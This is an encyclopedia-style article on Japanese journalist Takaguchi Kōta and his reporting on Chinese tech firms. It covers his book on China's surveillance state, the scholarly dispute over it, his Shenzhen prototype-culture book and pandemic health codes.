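# Takaguchi Kōta, Japanese journalist and author on China's technology sector

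## Study, first years as a journalist and main outlets

Takaguchi Kōta (高口康太, born 1976) is a Japanese journalist who writes about Chinese companies, the Chinese economy and the Chinese community in Japan. His best-known book is *The Happy Surveillance State: China* (2019), on surveillance and consent, which he wrote with the economist Kajitani Kai. He has an audience in government as well as among magazine readers. In October 2020 he and Itō Asei, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, briefed a Cabinet Office panel made up mostly of professors on the strategies of Chinese IT companies. Each had about fifteen minutes before the discussion opened, according to the minutes, *第６回国際政治経済懇談会 議事録* (2020). A likely reason for this interest is that Japanese companies now borrow ideas from Chinese ones. *中国IT企業の現状と展望* (2023), his slides for a talk on the state and prospects of Chinese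 IT companies, lists mobile payment, short video, live-streamed shopping and consumer loans based on behavioural data among the ideas that have spread from China to Japan.

### Chiba University and Kinbricks Now

Takaguchi comes from Chiba Prefecture, next to Tokyo, and did his graduate work in the humanities and social sciences at Chiba University. *Kota Takaguchi*, a short English profile from 2019, describes him as "dropping out after acquiring the credits for his Doctoral Degree". This is a recognised status in Japan, called *tan'i shutoku taigaku* (単位取得退学), or withdrawal after obtaining the credits, though the English wording suggests failure. Doctoral students who have completed the coursework but have not had a dissertation accepted can leave and list the status on a CV. Universities hire people who hold it, particularly in the humanities and social sciences, and some of them finish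 the doctorate years later. Chiba University later gave Takaguchi a visiting post.

Neither the 2019 profile nor the self-introduction in his 2023 slides mentions a research field, a period of residence in China or a first employer. It is therefore hard to judge how much of his knowledge of the country comes from living there and how much from reporting trips and reading.

By 2019 he was running his own news site on China, Kinbricks Now, alongside his magazine work. Japanese sites devoted to Chinese news go back to the early 2000s. Arita's essay on the problems of internet media in Japan, *日本におけるインターネットメディアの課題*, describes working at Searchina, which Arita regards as the pioneer of online China reporting, during the decade in which the internet became a news medium in its own right. Arita warns that the account rests mainly on memory. Arita had prepared for the work by studying Chinese at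 university, with classes every morning for the first two years and then a seminar that read the *People's Daily*.

Kinbricks Now most clearly helped Takaguchi by giving him a name under which people could find him. In 2023 he introduced himself to an audience as a visiting associate professor and a special analyst for the business magazine *Weekly Diamond*, but the Twitter account, Facebook page and email address on his last slide still carried the site's name. The site may also have brought him his first magazine commissions, though the 2019 profile mentions the site and the magazines without linking them.

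### Two early paperbacks

Takaguchi has written several of his books as shinsho, small, cheap Japanese paperbacks that explain current subjects to general readers. One example of the format is *中国(チャイナ)4.0* (2016), the strategist Edward Luttwak's book on Chinese foreign policy, which has 207 pages and is 18 centimetres tall. Its subtitle refers to a Chinese empire running amok, and the library catalogue describes it as the truth about a "dangerous neighbour". Takaguchi's *なぜ、習近平は激怒したのか* ("Why Was Xi Jinping Furious?"), published by Shodensha, has a similarly dramatic title.

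Takaguchi's *現代中国経営者列伝* (April 2017), roughly "Lives of Modern Chinese Business Leaders", tells the history of the contemporary Chinese economy through eight entrepreneurs. He argues that China went through something like the Meiji Restoration and Japan's post-war high growth at the same time. The Meiji Restoration began the rebuilding of Japan's institutions on modern lines in 1868, nearly a century before the high growth of the 1950s and 1960s made the country rich. In his account, Chinese founders had to deal with both in a frenzied period when the rules of business were changing and there were fortunes to be made.

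The opening chapter contrasts Japan's "lost twenty years", the long stagnation after its asset bubble burst, with what he calls "fun growth". It also has a section on reading Chinese economic history through *lizhi* books, motivational literature about how people became successful. These books are an unusual source and flatter their subjects, so a historian would need to check their accounts of what happened inside a company against other sources. They are better evidence of what ambitious Chinese readers admired and wanted to copy, which is relevant to why so many people started companies.

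Telling the story through eight people also has a drawback. The book includes only people who succeeded, so a reader cannot tell how much of their success was due to character and how much to a market in which somebody was going to get rich. The Meiji comparison offsets this a little by emphasizing the period.

Takaguchi made the same three-way comparison in a talk that was part of a "class" on choosing a career. He asked whether China, Japan, or the Japan of the past was the best place to take a job. Takasu Masakazu, who later edited a book on Shenzhen with Takaguchi, posted the talk online in February 2018 in *中国と日本と昔の日本、就職するならどれだ* (Takasu, 2018).

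### Following start-ups on site

Takaguchi's reporting focuses on companies at an earlier stage than those of the eight entrepreneurs, who were already clearly successful. According to the 2019 profile, he concentrates on Chinese venture companies, follows them on site, and studies how they develop and how their development affects economic growth.

In *中国： 深圳のスタートアップとそのエコシステム（増訂版）*, Kimura (2016) reported from Hong Kong that about 13 to 24 percent of Chinese adults were preparing to start a business or had just started one, against 3 to 5 percent in Japan. The measure covers new businesses of any kind, so most of these people may not have been technology founders. Growth was slowing at the time, and the government was promoting "mass entrepreneurship". Kimura argued that anyone who looked only at the stagnating parts of the economy would misread where it was going, because many new firms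 were appearing in some industries.

Investment grew even faster than the number of founders. According to figures from the research firm Zero2IPO, which Takaguchi reproduced in his 2023 talk, angel, venture and private equity investment in China rose from about 104 billion yuan in 2010 to 1.21 trillion in 2017, and the number of deals rose from 1,180 to 10,144. Part of the early capital was American and came through the variable interest entity (VIE) scheme, in which foreigners buy shares in an offshore company that controls the Chinese business by contract instead of owning it. In 2000, the portal company Sina became the first to list on the Nasdaq this way. Chinese regulators argued for years over whether to treat such firms as foreign.

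Takaguchi's slides give a fairly good reason to go and look in person rather than rely on statistics, though he does not present it as a defence of his method. In one slide, he asks whether China's digital economy is really worth 900 trillion yen and Japan's 40 trillion. The next slide, on the difficulty of such statistics, splits the Chinese figure, which comes from a government-affiliated research academy, into two parts. The information and communications industry proper made up 7.3 percent of GDP in 2005 and 7.4 percent in 2017, so it grew about as fast as the economy as a whole. The "applied" part, meaning the digital share of other industries, rose from 7.0 to 25.4 percent. Almost all of the rise in the digital economy's share of GDP therefore depends on how much of a factory's or a shop's output the statisticians decide to call digital.

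Examples from the same talk show what such a number leaves out. Takaguchi's "IT companies" include a childcare business, a firm selling software to manage the clearing of land for redevelopment, and the coffee chain Luckin, which he calls a tech coffee shop and whose app also sells computers. Anyone who opens the app can see how far the firm has moved from coffee. But on site visits a reporter sees only the companies that agree to a visit, and a few well-chosen firms cannot show how common their experience is. The second step of the method, from the firm to the growth of the economy, is harder and needs the kind of data that Takaguchi distrusts in its official form.

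### What he means by a platform

Many of the companies he writes about are platform companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose apps connect buyers, sellers and workers and record what they do. In *中国で進むDXの本質とはなにか*, his slides for the Cabinet Office, Takaguchi (2020) treats this kind of matching as the particular strength of Chinese IT firms. He defines a platform as something that connects two groups in different positions. The simplest example is online shopping, which connects sellers with buyers. Food delivery and ride-hailing work the same way, and he extends the idea to news portals, which connect many publishers with readers, and to video sites, which connect influencers with viewers.

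The company gets a record of each transaction because it passes through the app, and Takaguchi spent much of the briefing on what firms can do once they share such records in a common form. His main example was Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm, which got six large delivery companies to adopt one data format for parcels. Cainiao could then send a parcel along a route that combined several companies' networks, and each company could see the others' freight in real time. It also built a shared database of addresses and had customers pick theirs from drop-down menus, so that everyone wrote the same address the same way. The hard part is persuading competitors to describe their parcels identically, since none of this needs a clever algorithm. A platform that sends them a large share of their business is well placed to do this.

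In slides from 2023, Takaguchi argued that the common explanation for these firms' growth, that protectionism and censorship kept American companies out, holds only in some fields. China barred foreign companies outright from news, video distribution and network services, and financial law had practically the same effect in payments. Censorship restricted them in search and social networks. Elsewhere, he argued, competition was free and Chinese firms won because they knew local customers better, as in online retail, where both eBay and Amazon lost. Retail is important to his argument because it produced Alibaba, and Chinese firms' success in a sector without such a ban is hard to explain by the Great Firewall alone. However, the slides give only an outline, and saying that Chinese firms "knew local customers better" comes close to restating that they won.

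Takaguchi acknowledges that Chinese companies copied foreign services. A table in the same talk pairs foreign services with their Chinese counterparts and gives their launch years: PayPal in 1998 and Alipay in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Youku in 2006, Twitter in 2006 and Weibo in 2009. Japanese business writers use the term "time-machine management" for bringing a business model from a market that already has it to one that does not yet. Smartphones led to a younger set of companies, including Meituan (2010), ByteDance and Didi (both 2012) and Pinduoduo (2015). By then, business models had also begun to move from China to Japan.

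### The magazines

Takaguchi has written mostly for business and general-interest magazines. The 2019 profile lists the business magazine *Weekly Tōyō Keizai*, *Wedge*, *Newsweek Japan* and Yahoo's featured news. In 2026, 東洋経済オンライン's *高口 康太*, his author page on Tōyō Keizai's website, listed *Weekly Tōyō Keizai*, *Wedge*, the general monthly *Bungeishunjū* and the fashion trade title *WWDJAPAN*. A profile by the Japan Forum on International Relations, a Tokyo think tank, lists the same four. All these lists give only examples, so the absence of *Newsweek Japan* and Yahoo from the later ones doesn't show that he stopped writing for them. His work for *WWDJAPAN* suggests that Chinese companies had also become of interest to people in clothing and retail.

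His subjects have changed less than the outlets he has written for. Each of these profiles, like his 2023 self-introduction, lists the Chinese economy, Chinese business and the Chinese community in Japan. His book titles rarely refer to the Chinese community in Japan.

By the summer of 2018, Japanese institutions were consulting Takaguchi on Chinese technology. In *IT大国 中国の前進* (Higashi, Itō and colleagues 2018), an issue of a series from the think tank NIRA, five invited experts discussed how China had turned so quickly from the world's factory into an advanced IT country and whether the effects would spread abroad. Takaguchi was the only journalist among them. Another of the five was Itō Asei, who briefed the Cabinet Office with him two years later. The others worked for research institutes or, in one case, for a consulting arm of NTT Data.

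His interests were already shifting. The 2019 profile lists "Chinese AI, Big Data, Privacy" and the governance of a "Surveillance Society" alongside venture capital and the mobile internet. The records Cainiao uses to route parcels are also useful to governments.

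## The 2019 book on surveillance and consent in China

Takaguchi and Kajitani examined the political use of such records in *The Happy Surveillance State: China* (幸福な監視国家・中国), a 254-page shinsho that NHK Publishing released in August 2019. Kajitani, born in 1970, teaches economics at Kobe University and studied for a time at Renmin University of China. According to the summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue, they start by asking why most Chinese people have no complaint about the government and large companies holding personal data and records of behaviour on the whole population, as they have come to do under Xi Jinping.

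The catalogue's list, which comes from a publishing-trade registry, has five chapters, though the printed book may have more. They cover whether China is a utopia or a dystopia, how its IT companies came to control data, how a "well-behaved society" appeared, why enthusiasm for democracy faded, and what "public" and "private" mean in China today. The book discusses the inhumanity of the camps in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government has interned Uyghurs and other Muslims, but no listed chapter title mentions the region. The catalogue doesn't credit chapters to individual authors. The chapter on IT companies is closest to Takaguchi's reporting and the one on public and private is closest to Kajitani's academic work, which suggests that they divided the writing but doesn't prove it.

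### Paternalism, utilitarianism and the dystopia question

*コロナ禍への監視国家中国と国民の対応* (Kajitani 2021), an article on China's response to the pandemic, restates the book's main idea. In a happy surveillance state, the authorities use big data to give citizens convenience and economic benefits, and use the same information to make society more stable and orderly. Kajitani describes this as paternalism combined with utilitarianism.

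He uses "paternalism" to mean that the state intervenes in people's lives for their own good, as when it sealed off Wuhan in 2020. In philosophy, utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being. Kajitani uses the word for officials who choose policies this way, and also for a popular attitude. *"Surveillance Socialization" of China and the Role of Civil Society* (Kajitani 2019) describes that attitude as putting convenience and security for society ahead of personal privacy. A person who thinks like this can know that the police have access to a camera and still be glad it is there. But total well-being can rise while a small group loses a great deal, and this matters for any judgement about Xinjiang.

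Other accounts from the time were darker. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (January 2019) described China as tightening its censorship while using big data and artificial intelligence to monitor 1.4 billion people. Some Japanese writers saw both benefits and dangers. Mue I's study of privacy law and social credit, *中国の社会信用システムから見る個人情報とプライバシー権保護* (2024), cites Noguchi Yukio, who noted that many Chinese people think well of facial recognition and credit scoring. Noguchi granted that scoring could reward honest people, but worried that the government would one day lower the scores of its critics.

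In 2019, Kajitani argued that one cannot draw a clear line between the acceptance of surveillance in China and in developed Western countries, because people in both places make the same trade. But he thought the political systems differed. In the West and Japan, he wrote, the debate had moved on to how civil society should keep companies and governments in check, whereas under Xi nobody could expect citizens to monitor the government effectively. The chances of stopping the abuse of surveillance are therefore very different, and most of the later argument about the book returns to this difference.

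### From a payment to a credit score

Sesame Credit (芝麻信用), a scoring service from Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Financial, is a good example of how the trade works. Suppose a woman in Hangzhou pays for her shopping and bills by phone. Ant keeps the records. Its software combines her purchases, payment history, use of other services and social connections into a score between 350 and 950, according to press reports excerpted in the Scrapbox page *社会信用システム*. A car rental firm that knows nothing else about her looks at the score and waives the deposit. She saves money and the firm takes less of a risk. If she books and pays through the same app, Ant also records another transaction.

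No one has to force her. The waived deposit benefits her today, while any harm from the data is uncertain and probably years away. If most people encounter data collection this way, it isn't very surprising that they tell pollsters they are satisfied.

Ōya Takehiro of Keio University makes a respectable argument in favour of such scores in *個人信用スコアの社会的意義*, which looks at scores built from payment records and from attributes such as education and property. He argues that individual businesses using the scores treat like cases alike, which is a basic principle of justice, and he therefore counts the scores as a tool against discrimination. For example, a rental clerk who relies on a score has less room to judge a customer by accent. The argument is weaker when the inputs are unequal, because a score that counts property and schooling will tend to favour people who grew up with both.

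Ōya worries most that a state might turn private scores into a single social credit system of its own. He connects this with "digital Leninism", the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's term, and argues that it conflicts with the basic principles of modern society. Company and state data were already not fully separate. According to the press reports on Sesame Credit, its data included information from the police and other public bodies. Data later passed from companies to the state too, when the pandemic health codes used phone locations from payment apps.

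### The government's system and the court blacklists

The social credit system is separate from Sesame Credit. Mue I traces the system to 1999, when a business owner in Shenzhen, almost bankrupt because of unpaid bills and stolen intellectual property, petitioned Premier Zhu Rongji. The owner had looked into American credit scoring and wanted something similar for China. The central bank and several ministries investigated, and a trial began in Shanghai that September. The early plans dealt mainly with companies. The government did not publish the outline that set up the system as a national project until 2014. It covered individuals, firms and government departments, with a target date of 2020.

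Mue I overgeneralizes in describing the authorities as condensing people's personal information into a credit score. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls the idea of a score for every citizen "more bogeyman than reality" and thinks other surveillance practices deserve the worry instead. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, likewise finds various systems at different levels of government and in different sectors. Some local governments run points schemes, but each sets its own criteria and rewards. A resident of one city may gain credit for volunteering, which has no obvious connection with repaying loans.

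Most of the penalties that foreigners have heard about come from the court blacklists. A court can list people who are able to meet a legal obligation, such as paying a debt, but do not, as well as people who hide assets or forge evidence. The authorities then publish each person's name and part of their identity number online. People on the list cannot fly, travel in higher-class train seats, stay in luxury hotels, or send a child to an expensive private school. According to the *Global Times* figures on the Scrapbox page, such restrictions had kept 11.14 million people off flights and 4.25 million off high-speed trains by the end of April 2018.

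This understandably appeals to anyone who has been owed money, but it also unfairly hurts people who did not default, such as children who have to change schools. Chinese legal scholars have made several complaints of this kind. Mue I cites one of them, Meng Rong, who objects that breaking a rule is different from being untrustworthy, yet Zhejiang province enters every administrative penalty in a person's credit record. More than fifty government memoranda set out rewards and punishments, but when Mue I wrote, China had no national law on social credit and standards varied from place to place. Most of these scholars still think the country needs such a system, but they want a law to govern it.

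### The "well-behaved society"

The third chapter concerns what the authors call the "well-behaved society" (お行儀のいい社会), in which blacklists and cameras put pressure on people to behave well. Mue I describes three networks: Safe Cities, which began in 2004; Skynet (天網), an urban police network with facial recognition from 2010; and Sharp Eyes (雪亮), which extended monitoring to villages from 2015. She puts the number of cameras at about 200 million in 2019 and almost 600 million in 2022. In some cities, large street screens show the faces of people who break traffic rules, sometimes with part of their identity numbers and without prior notice.

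The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in July 2022 that murder, rape, robbery, arson and other serious crimes had fallen by 64.4 percent since 2012, and drunk-driving accidents by 70 percent. Mue I attributes much of the decline to surveillance and social credit. The figures are weak evidence for that, since the government that runs the cameras also counts the crimes. Chinese people also became a good deal richer in those ten years and stopped carrying cash, and both changes would have reduced robbery even without cameras. For the book's question, though, the actual cause may matter less than what people believe, and people who feel safer and see cameras everywhere may well connect the two.

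### Democracy, and the public and the private

The fourth chapter discusses why the enthusiasm for democratisation disappeared. Kajitani's 2021 article contains evidence for two possible explanations, satisfaction and fear, from events after the book came out. In January and February 2020, people angry at the cover-up in Wuhan criticised the government openly online, and well-known professors and human rights lawyers signed a public letter demanding free speech. Kajitani writes that the criticism shrank after the state's measures began to succeed against the virus, which fits the idea of a happy surveillance state very well. But he also reports that the authorities had punished the doctor Li Wenliang for "spreading rumours" about the disease and detained two citizen journalists, Chen Qiushi and Fang Bin. People who had seen this had good reason to stop criticising the government, whether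 or not they were satisfied with it.

The fifth chapter, on public and private, is closely related to Kajitani's 2019 article. In the article, he describes a government that stimulates people's economic desires while it becomes more authoritarian. Civil society, as he uses the term, grows from people pursuing their private interests. The difficult question for him is how such people also come to form a public that could discuss common affairs and hold power to account. He adds that Chinese scholars debate civil society a great deal but mean different things by it, depending on their politics.

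With Sesame Credit, for example, each customer deals with the company alone, as a consumer, and gets a benefit. Customers never have to discuss with one another what the company or the police should be allowed to know. Millions of sensible private decisions can therefore produce an arrangement that nobody voted for. The same is true in Tokyo or London, but newspapers there can campaign against the arrangement and courts can strike it down.

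### Suzuki's review and Kajitani's reply

Suzuki Ken, a scholar of Chinese law, reviewed the book in 2020 in *Gendai Chūgoku* (現代中国, no. 94). According to Kajitani's 2021 account, Suzuki gave the book some credit for its case for controlling surveillance technology through civic debate and for its remarks on the camps in Xinjiang, but concluded that it endorsed a dictatorship's pursuit of total surveillance. Kajitani calls this verdict one-sided, but his reply quotes very little of Suzuki's reasoning.

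If Suzuki meant that the authors approve of the Chinese system, his own evidence seems to contradict the charge. They want citizens to control surveillance and call the government's camps inhuman, and explaining why people accept something is different from recommending it. Kajitani's later work also suggests that he doesn't approve of the system. In his 2021 article on how to get beyond utilitarianism, he attacks the New Left thinker Wang Hui for celebrating China's pandemic campaign while ignoring the migrant workers who bore its burdens.

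The charge is more persuasive as a claim about the book's effect. A cheap paperback with "happy" in its title argues to Japanese readers that most Chinese people don't mind surveillance, for reasons much like anyone else's. Some readers will conclude that there is little to object to, whatever the authors add about Xinjiang. Kajitani himself did not expect civic control, the remedy Suzuki praised, to work under Xi. Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019) similarly argues that foreigners misunderstand social credit, but that China also lacks the free media and independent courts that could slow down a government experimenting with new technology.

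Kajitani defended the book with a distinction from Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice*. One approach, which Sen calls transcendental institutionalism, is to define justice in advance from universal principles, as Kant and Rawls did, and measure how far a society falls short. Sen prefers to compare a society with its own recent state and ask whether particular injustices are disappearing, so a country can deserve credit for improving even if it is still very far from the ideal. Kajitani thought Suzuki took the first approach, and argued that someone who thinks that way will refuse to recognise China as a partner in dialogue because it falls so far short. He believed that one can condemn injustices in China and also discuss shared problems with it, and that universal norms cannot develop without such mutual recognition.

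He is right that criticism and dialogue are compatible, but his reading of Suzuki is much less well supported. He says the review makes no sense unless Suzuki puts refusing recognition first. However, a reviewer who cared only about consequences could have reached the same verdict by thinking that the book would make surveillance easier to defend.

Sen's comparative test also gives a harsh result for Xinjiang, where the dispute is sharpest. In *「血筋を絶やし、ルーツを絶やせ」*, Human Rights Watch (2021) examined the campaign against "violent terrorism" that the government began there in May 2014. With a clinic at Stanford Law School, it concluded that the government had committed, and was still committing, crimes against humanity against Turkic Muslims. In international law, these are certain grave acts that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. This was worse than what came before,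 and one can see that without relying on Kant or Rawls. Kajitani does not dispute the abuses, but once the comparison includes them, Sen's method supports criticism of the surveillance state at least as much as patience with it.

The method is also hard to apply where the government controls the evidence. If the only figures for crime and public confidence come from the Party's newspaper, an outsider cannot easily tell whether either has actually improved. Sen himself considered open public discussion very important for this sort of comparison.

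Kajitani also makes a claim that is easier to challenge. Drawing on Hegel's theory of recognition, he argues that China's strict pandemic controls were not merely imposed by a dictatorship, because they worked through institutions that people recognised. His evidence is that nobody in the West or Japan called for the same controls, even after they had clearly succeeded. This is decent evidence that a policy needs social acceptance in a democracy, but it doesn't show whether people in China accepted the policy freely or had no way to refuse it.

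### What Takaguchi has written himself

Kajitani signed the reply alone, so it may not reflect how Takaguchi would defend the book. In October 2021, Takaguchi reviewed a book on a related subject, Itō Asei's *デジタル化する新興国* (2021), in the journal *Chūgoku Kenkyū Geppō*. He and Itō had briefed the Cabinet Office together a year earlier. In the subtitle, Itō asks whether digitalisation will let emerging countries overtake rich ones or bring in a surveillance society.

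Takaguchi begins with Japan being overtaken in digital business. He praises Itō's fieldwork in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia, and says that the book speaks to a sense of crisis among many Japanese. He writes that Japan had been losing in digital business for twenty years, first to American platforms and then to China, and that the pandemic exposed how few people could work remotely and how badly the contact-tracing app and vaccination records had gone. As in his earlier books, he writes as a business reporter and treats Chinese technology largely as a measure of what Japan has failed to do. This may help explain why his 2019 book gives so much room to what people gain from surveillance.

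### How far the consent is real

The idea of a happy surveillance state depends on the factual claim that most people in China accept the bargain. Mue I reports a survey that seems to support this claim strongly. For four months from October 2020, a Beijing association that promotes business credit surveyed residents of the city's sixteen districts anonymously online. Respondents rated the social credit system 9.3 out of 10 on average, and only 0.51 percent gave it 5 or less.

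The answers to narrower questions are more mixed. Seventy percent were satisfied with the protection of personal information, a much less enthusiastic response than 9.3 out of 10. Forty-two percent wanted the law to stress privacy, the right to know and the right to object, and the same share wanted to stop the criteria from expanding. When the association asked where trustworthiness needed strengthening, 59 percent named the government and 50 percent the judicial authorities. Quite a few respondents seem to have liked social credit partly because they hoped it would discipline officials. That hope, which a government could fail to fulfil, is different from a willingness to trade privacy for convenience.

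The 9.3 may not reflect what respondents really thought. The association asked about a government project, and the results appeared on Credit China, the government's website for that project. Respondents were promised anonymity, but the authorities in China can usually connect a phone to a name. Mue I would have preferred to do fieldwork but could not travel to mainland China during the pandemic.

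Survey researchers can partly solve this problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, then ask everyone only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual revealing their view of it. If this share is much lower than the share who approve when asked directly, some of the approval was caution. The Beijing percentages come from direct questions, so they can't separate caution from real approval.

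Longer conversations also help, because people can explain what they are weighing. Ariane Ollier-Malaterre's book *Living with Digital Surveillance in China* examines how Chinese citizens talk about technology, privacy and government. Trauth-Goik (2023), in a piece of the same name, recommends it to readers who want a more nuanced picture. However, a nervous person can be as careful with an interviewer as with a questionnaire.

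Recent research covers how officials run surveillance more than what the public thinks of it. Szwajnoch's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, studies how the social credit system took shape within a fragmented bureaucracy. Work on the borderlands shows the coercive side more clearly. In *Surveillance State*, Chin and Lin (2022) had already warned against treating all digital surveillance as oppression, and contrasted Xinjiang with wealthy cities such as Hangzhou. In *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, Tatlow and Feng (October 2026) described a report by Mishel Kondi of the research group C4ADS, who used more than 300,000 procurement records to study digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The Beijing survey had no respondents in these four places.

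## Shenzhen start-ups and digital control in the pandemic, 2020 to 2022

Takaguchi returned to start-ups in his next book, *Prototype City: Shenzhen and Global Innovation*, which he edited with Takasu Masakazu, an engineer who promotes do-it-yourself hardware. KADOKAWA published it in the summer of 2020. Takasu's *Our book PROTOTYPE CITY introduced the newspaper in Shenzhen, by Shenzhen Daily* (2020) gives the date as the end of July. Shenzhen Daily's *Japanese maker-culture advocate publishes book on SZ* (2020) describes a 264-page book by six people, including the two editors. The other four are the software engineer and entrepreneur Sawada Shō, the economist and author Yamagata Hiroo, Fujioka Junichi, who owns a company in Shenzhen's Bao'an district, and Itō Asei.

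The six belong to the Nico-Tech Shenzhen Community, a group active since 2014. Takasu studied cultural anthropology and sociology before he turned to engineering, and he moved to Shenzhen in 2018.

### Building before planning

The book won the 37th Masayoshi Ohira Memorial Prize. In their award statement in *The 37th Masayoshi Ohira Memorial Prizes award recipient*, Takaguchi, Takasu and colleagues argue that people can only understand something truly new by making prototypes, experimenting and thinking about the results together. They believe Shenzhen itself developed more through hands-on experiment than through theory.

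Takasu (2017) had already given part of the reason in slides for a talk. Open-source software, which spread from about 2000, and cloud computing, which spread from about 2005, let small teams build very large web services. Takasu then traces a sequence from "planning first" and "financing first" through "prototype first" to "making first". The reasoning is mostly about cost. A plan is a set of guesses about what customers want and what a factory can make. Checking those guesses on paper for a long time makes sense when a prototype costs a year's salary, but when one takes a week's work and a few parts, building it is the cheaper way to find out which guess was wrong.

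Takasu's company, Switch Science, shows how this works for physical goods. It distributes open-source hardware tools and components, whose designs anyone can copy and alter, and it works with start-ups in Shenzhen. For example, an engineer who wants to sell a soil sensor to people with balcony gardens, but has no one to pay for a year of market research, could buy a ready-made circuit board, build five sensors and take them to a Maker Faire, where hobbyists and small firms show what they have made. If visitors like the sensor but say they would never remember to charge it, she can put a larger battery in the next batch. Takasu told the newspaper that independent hardware of this kind serves small numbers of customers, and that its makers have unusual ideas and no investors.

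The approach depends on mistakes doing little harm and being easy to undo, as with a soil sensor but not a bridge. The contributors were also not neutral. According to their prize statement, the group's activities led to several joint projects with Shenzhen entrepreneurs and engineers. The statement also presents official slogans such as "reform and opening up" and "Internet Plus" as expressions of the same spirit of experiment. This closeness presumably helped the contributors see how products get made, but it probably didn't help them ask who loses when a city or government experiments.

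### Itō's distinction between use and technology

The idea appears on a larger scale in Itō's October 2020 book on digitalising emerging economies. Itō asked how poorer countries could overtake rich ones in some digital services, when catching up is usually much easier than overtaking. In his October 2021 review, Takaguchi quotes Itō's answer that these countries make more attempts. Companies can experiment because regulation is loose, and they can see what to try from obvious social problems. Takaguchi points out the paradox that conditions once considered defects now speed up development.

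Itō describes two ways this happens. Where buyers have good reason to distrust sellers, a platform company that vouches for both sides solves a problem that hardly exists in a country with reliable shops. Where there are few cash machines, people can skip them and go straight to paying by phone. Takaguchi remarks that the two are hard to separate, because the shortage of cash machines is itself a problem for someone to solve.

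The distinction Takaguchi stresses most is one that Itō also makes. Large IT companies, mainly American ones, supply the underlying technology and infrastructure, while emerging countries excel at applying it and getting it into daily use. Itō (2021) says in *Digitalizing Emerging Economies* that the book grew out of a feeling, on Indian streets and in Chinese restaurants, that other countries were ahead of Japan in using digital technology.

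Takaguchi adds his own view that people often mistake the digital growth of emerging countries for a reversal in technological strength. He writes that the speed of practical use is a separate measure and cannot be compared with technological strength. For example, a noodle shop in Shenzhen where everyone pays by phone is in one sense ahead of a cash-only shop in Tokyo, even if the phones in both run an American operating system.

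This was a useful correction for Japanese readers who had gone from ignoring Chinese technology to fearing it. But the axes are probably less separate than Takaguchi suggests. A company with hundreds of millions of users can use the money and data it gets from them to develop its own technology, so a lead in use can become a lead in technology after some years.

The review also covers the risks Itō describes in his book. Dependence on foreign core technology is a weakness, and digitalisation can destroy jobs, create monopolies, spread false news and strengthen authoritarian governments. Itō considers these dangers greater in emerging countries than in rich ones, partly because few news organisations in emerging countries are large and good enough to check facts. He still wants Japan to join the experiments as a "co-creation partner", which is close to what the Nico-Tech group was already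 doing in Shenzhen.

### Shenzhen in February 2020

In *The Reality and Illusion of China's "COVID Containment"*, a shinsho from Chūōkōron-Shinsha, Takaguchi asks how far this skill at practical use extends to governing people. The subtitle is a question about whether digital surveillance can control 1.4 billion people. Moriyama Hiroyuki (2022) summarised the book that April in *中国报*, an Asahi Research Center newsletter, and described it as mainly about "digital China".

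Takaguchi visited Shenzhen on 17 February 2020, four weeks after China acknowledged the epidemic. At a McDonald's that no longer let customers in, people ordered by phone and waited outside. A worker put each order on a long table at the entrance and withdrew to a safe distance before the customer stepped forward to take it. Moriyama compares the scene to an exchange of hostages. Takaguchi also saw many people out walking and jogging despite the restrictions, all in masks and well apart, and found it a strange sight, though Japanese streets looked much the same a few months later.

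The book dates the turning point for digital China to 2014. Smartphones were spreading, and full 4G service began at the end of that year. The authorities had started issuing identity cards with chips in 2004, and since the old cards were valid for ten years, Takaguchi reckons that everyone had a chip card by then. Together, these changes allowed apps to reliably identify the person holding the phone. Takaguchi also reports that the government can use companies' consumer analysis tools to monitor opinion online with only small changes. The happy surveillance state relies on the same use of data for both commercial and government purposes.

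### How a health code worked

齋藤's *新習慣！ビッグデータを活用した「北京健康宝（Health Kit）」の導入* explains China's health codes for Japanese local governments. A man arriving in Hangzhou by train, for example, enters his identity number in an app and reports whether he feels ill or has met anyone infected. The system compares his answers with location data and travel records held by companies and the government, then gives him a colour for his level of risk. If the records show that he was near an outbreak, his code can turn yellow or red even if he feels well.

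*China's Health Code* (Zhao, 2022) describes a system in which green allowed people to move around, yellow meant seven days of quarantine at home and red meant fourteen, with some local variations. Japan's contact-tracing app COCOA, by contrast, did not identify its users. The Chinese codes were nominally voluntary, but people who refused to show one could not enter many offices and shops.

Hangzhou launched the first health code with Alibaba on 11 February 2020, and more than a hundred cities reportedly had one within a week. This was perhaps the largest example of releasing a product first and planning it afterwards, and the codes had the usual faults of a prototype. TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) describes a patchwork of local systems that sometimes contradicted one another. When one *Financial Times* reporter returned to Beijing, officials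 said to use the district's app instead of the city's. A mistaken red code could confine someone for two weeks, a more serious consequence than the few sales an engineer loses over a faulty soil sensor.

The codes also fit Itō's distinction. Liu (2021) argues in *Old Regime, New Tech* that the technology behind China's pandemic apps was neither home-grown nor cutting-edge. China was unusual in how quickly it got almost everyone to use them.

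### Software and neighbourhood staff

Moriyama doesn't report whether Takaguchi answered yes or no to the subtitle's question, or how much credit he gave to software and how much to people. The word "illusion" in the title suggests that Takaguchi thought the popular picture of total digital control was at least partly wrong. His account of 2014 explains why China could build the codes so fast, but it doesn't establish that they contained the virus.

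Some Japanese analysts did make the larger claim. Saitō Naoto (2020), an economist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, credited health codes with much of China's success in ending the first wave and suppressing later clusters. He also warned that the Communist Party might use them as a new tool for making its rule permanent. The dates support only part of his argument about the virus. By his own account, the government began to restrict movement severely in late January, but Hangzhou had no code until 11 February, so health codes cannot explain the first weeks of control.

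Digital control can explain more of the reopening. Economic activity started to return to normal in March, and output fell 6.8 percent year on year in the first quarter, then grew 3.2 percent in the second. According to Zhao, the health codes replaced handwritten health declarations and printed permits for work and travel. Without them, every station and office block would have needed someone to check those papers. The codes probably made it much easier to let most people out while keeping a few at home.

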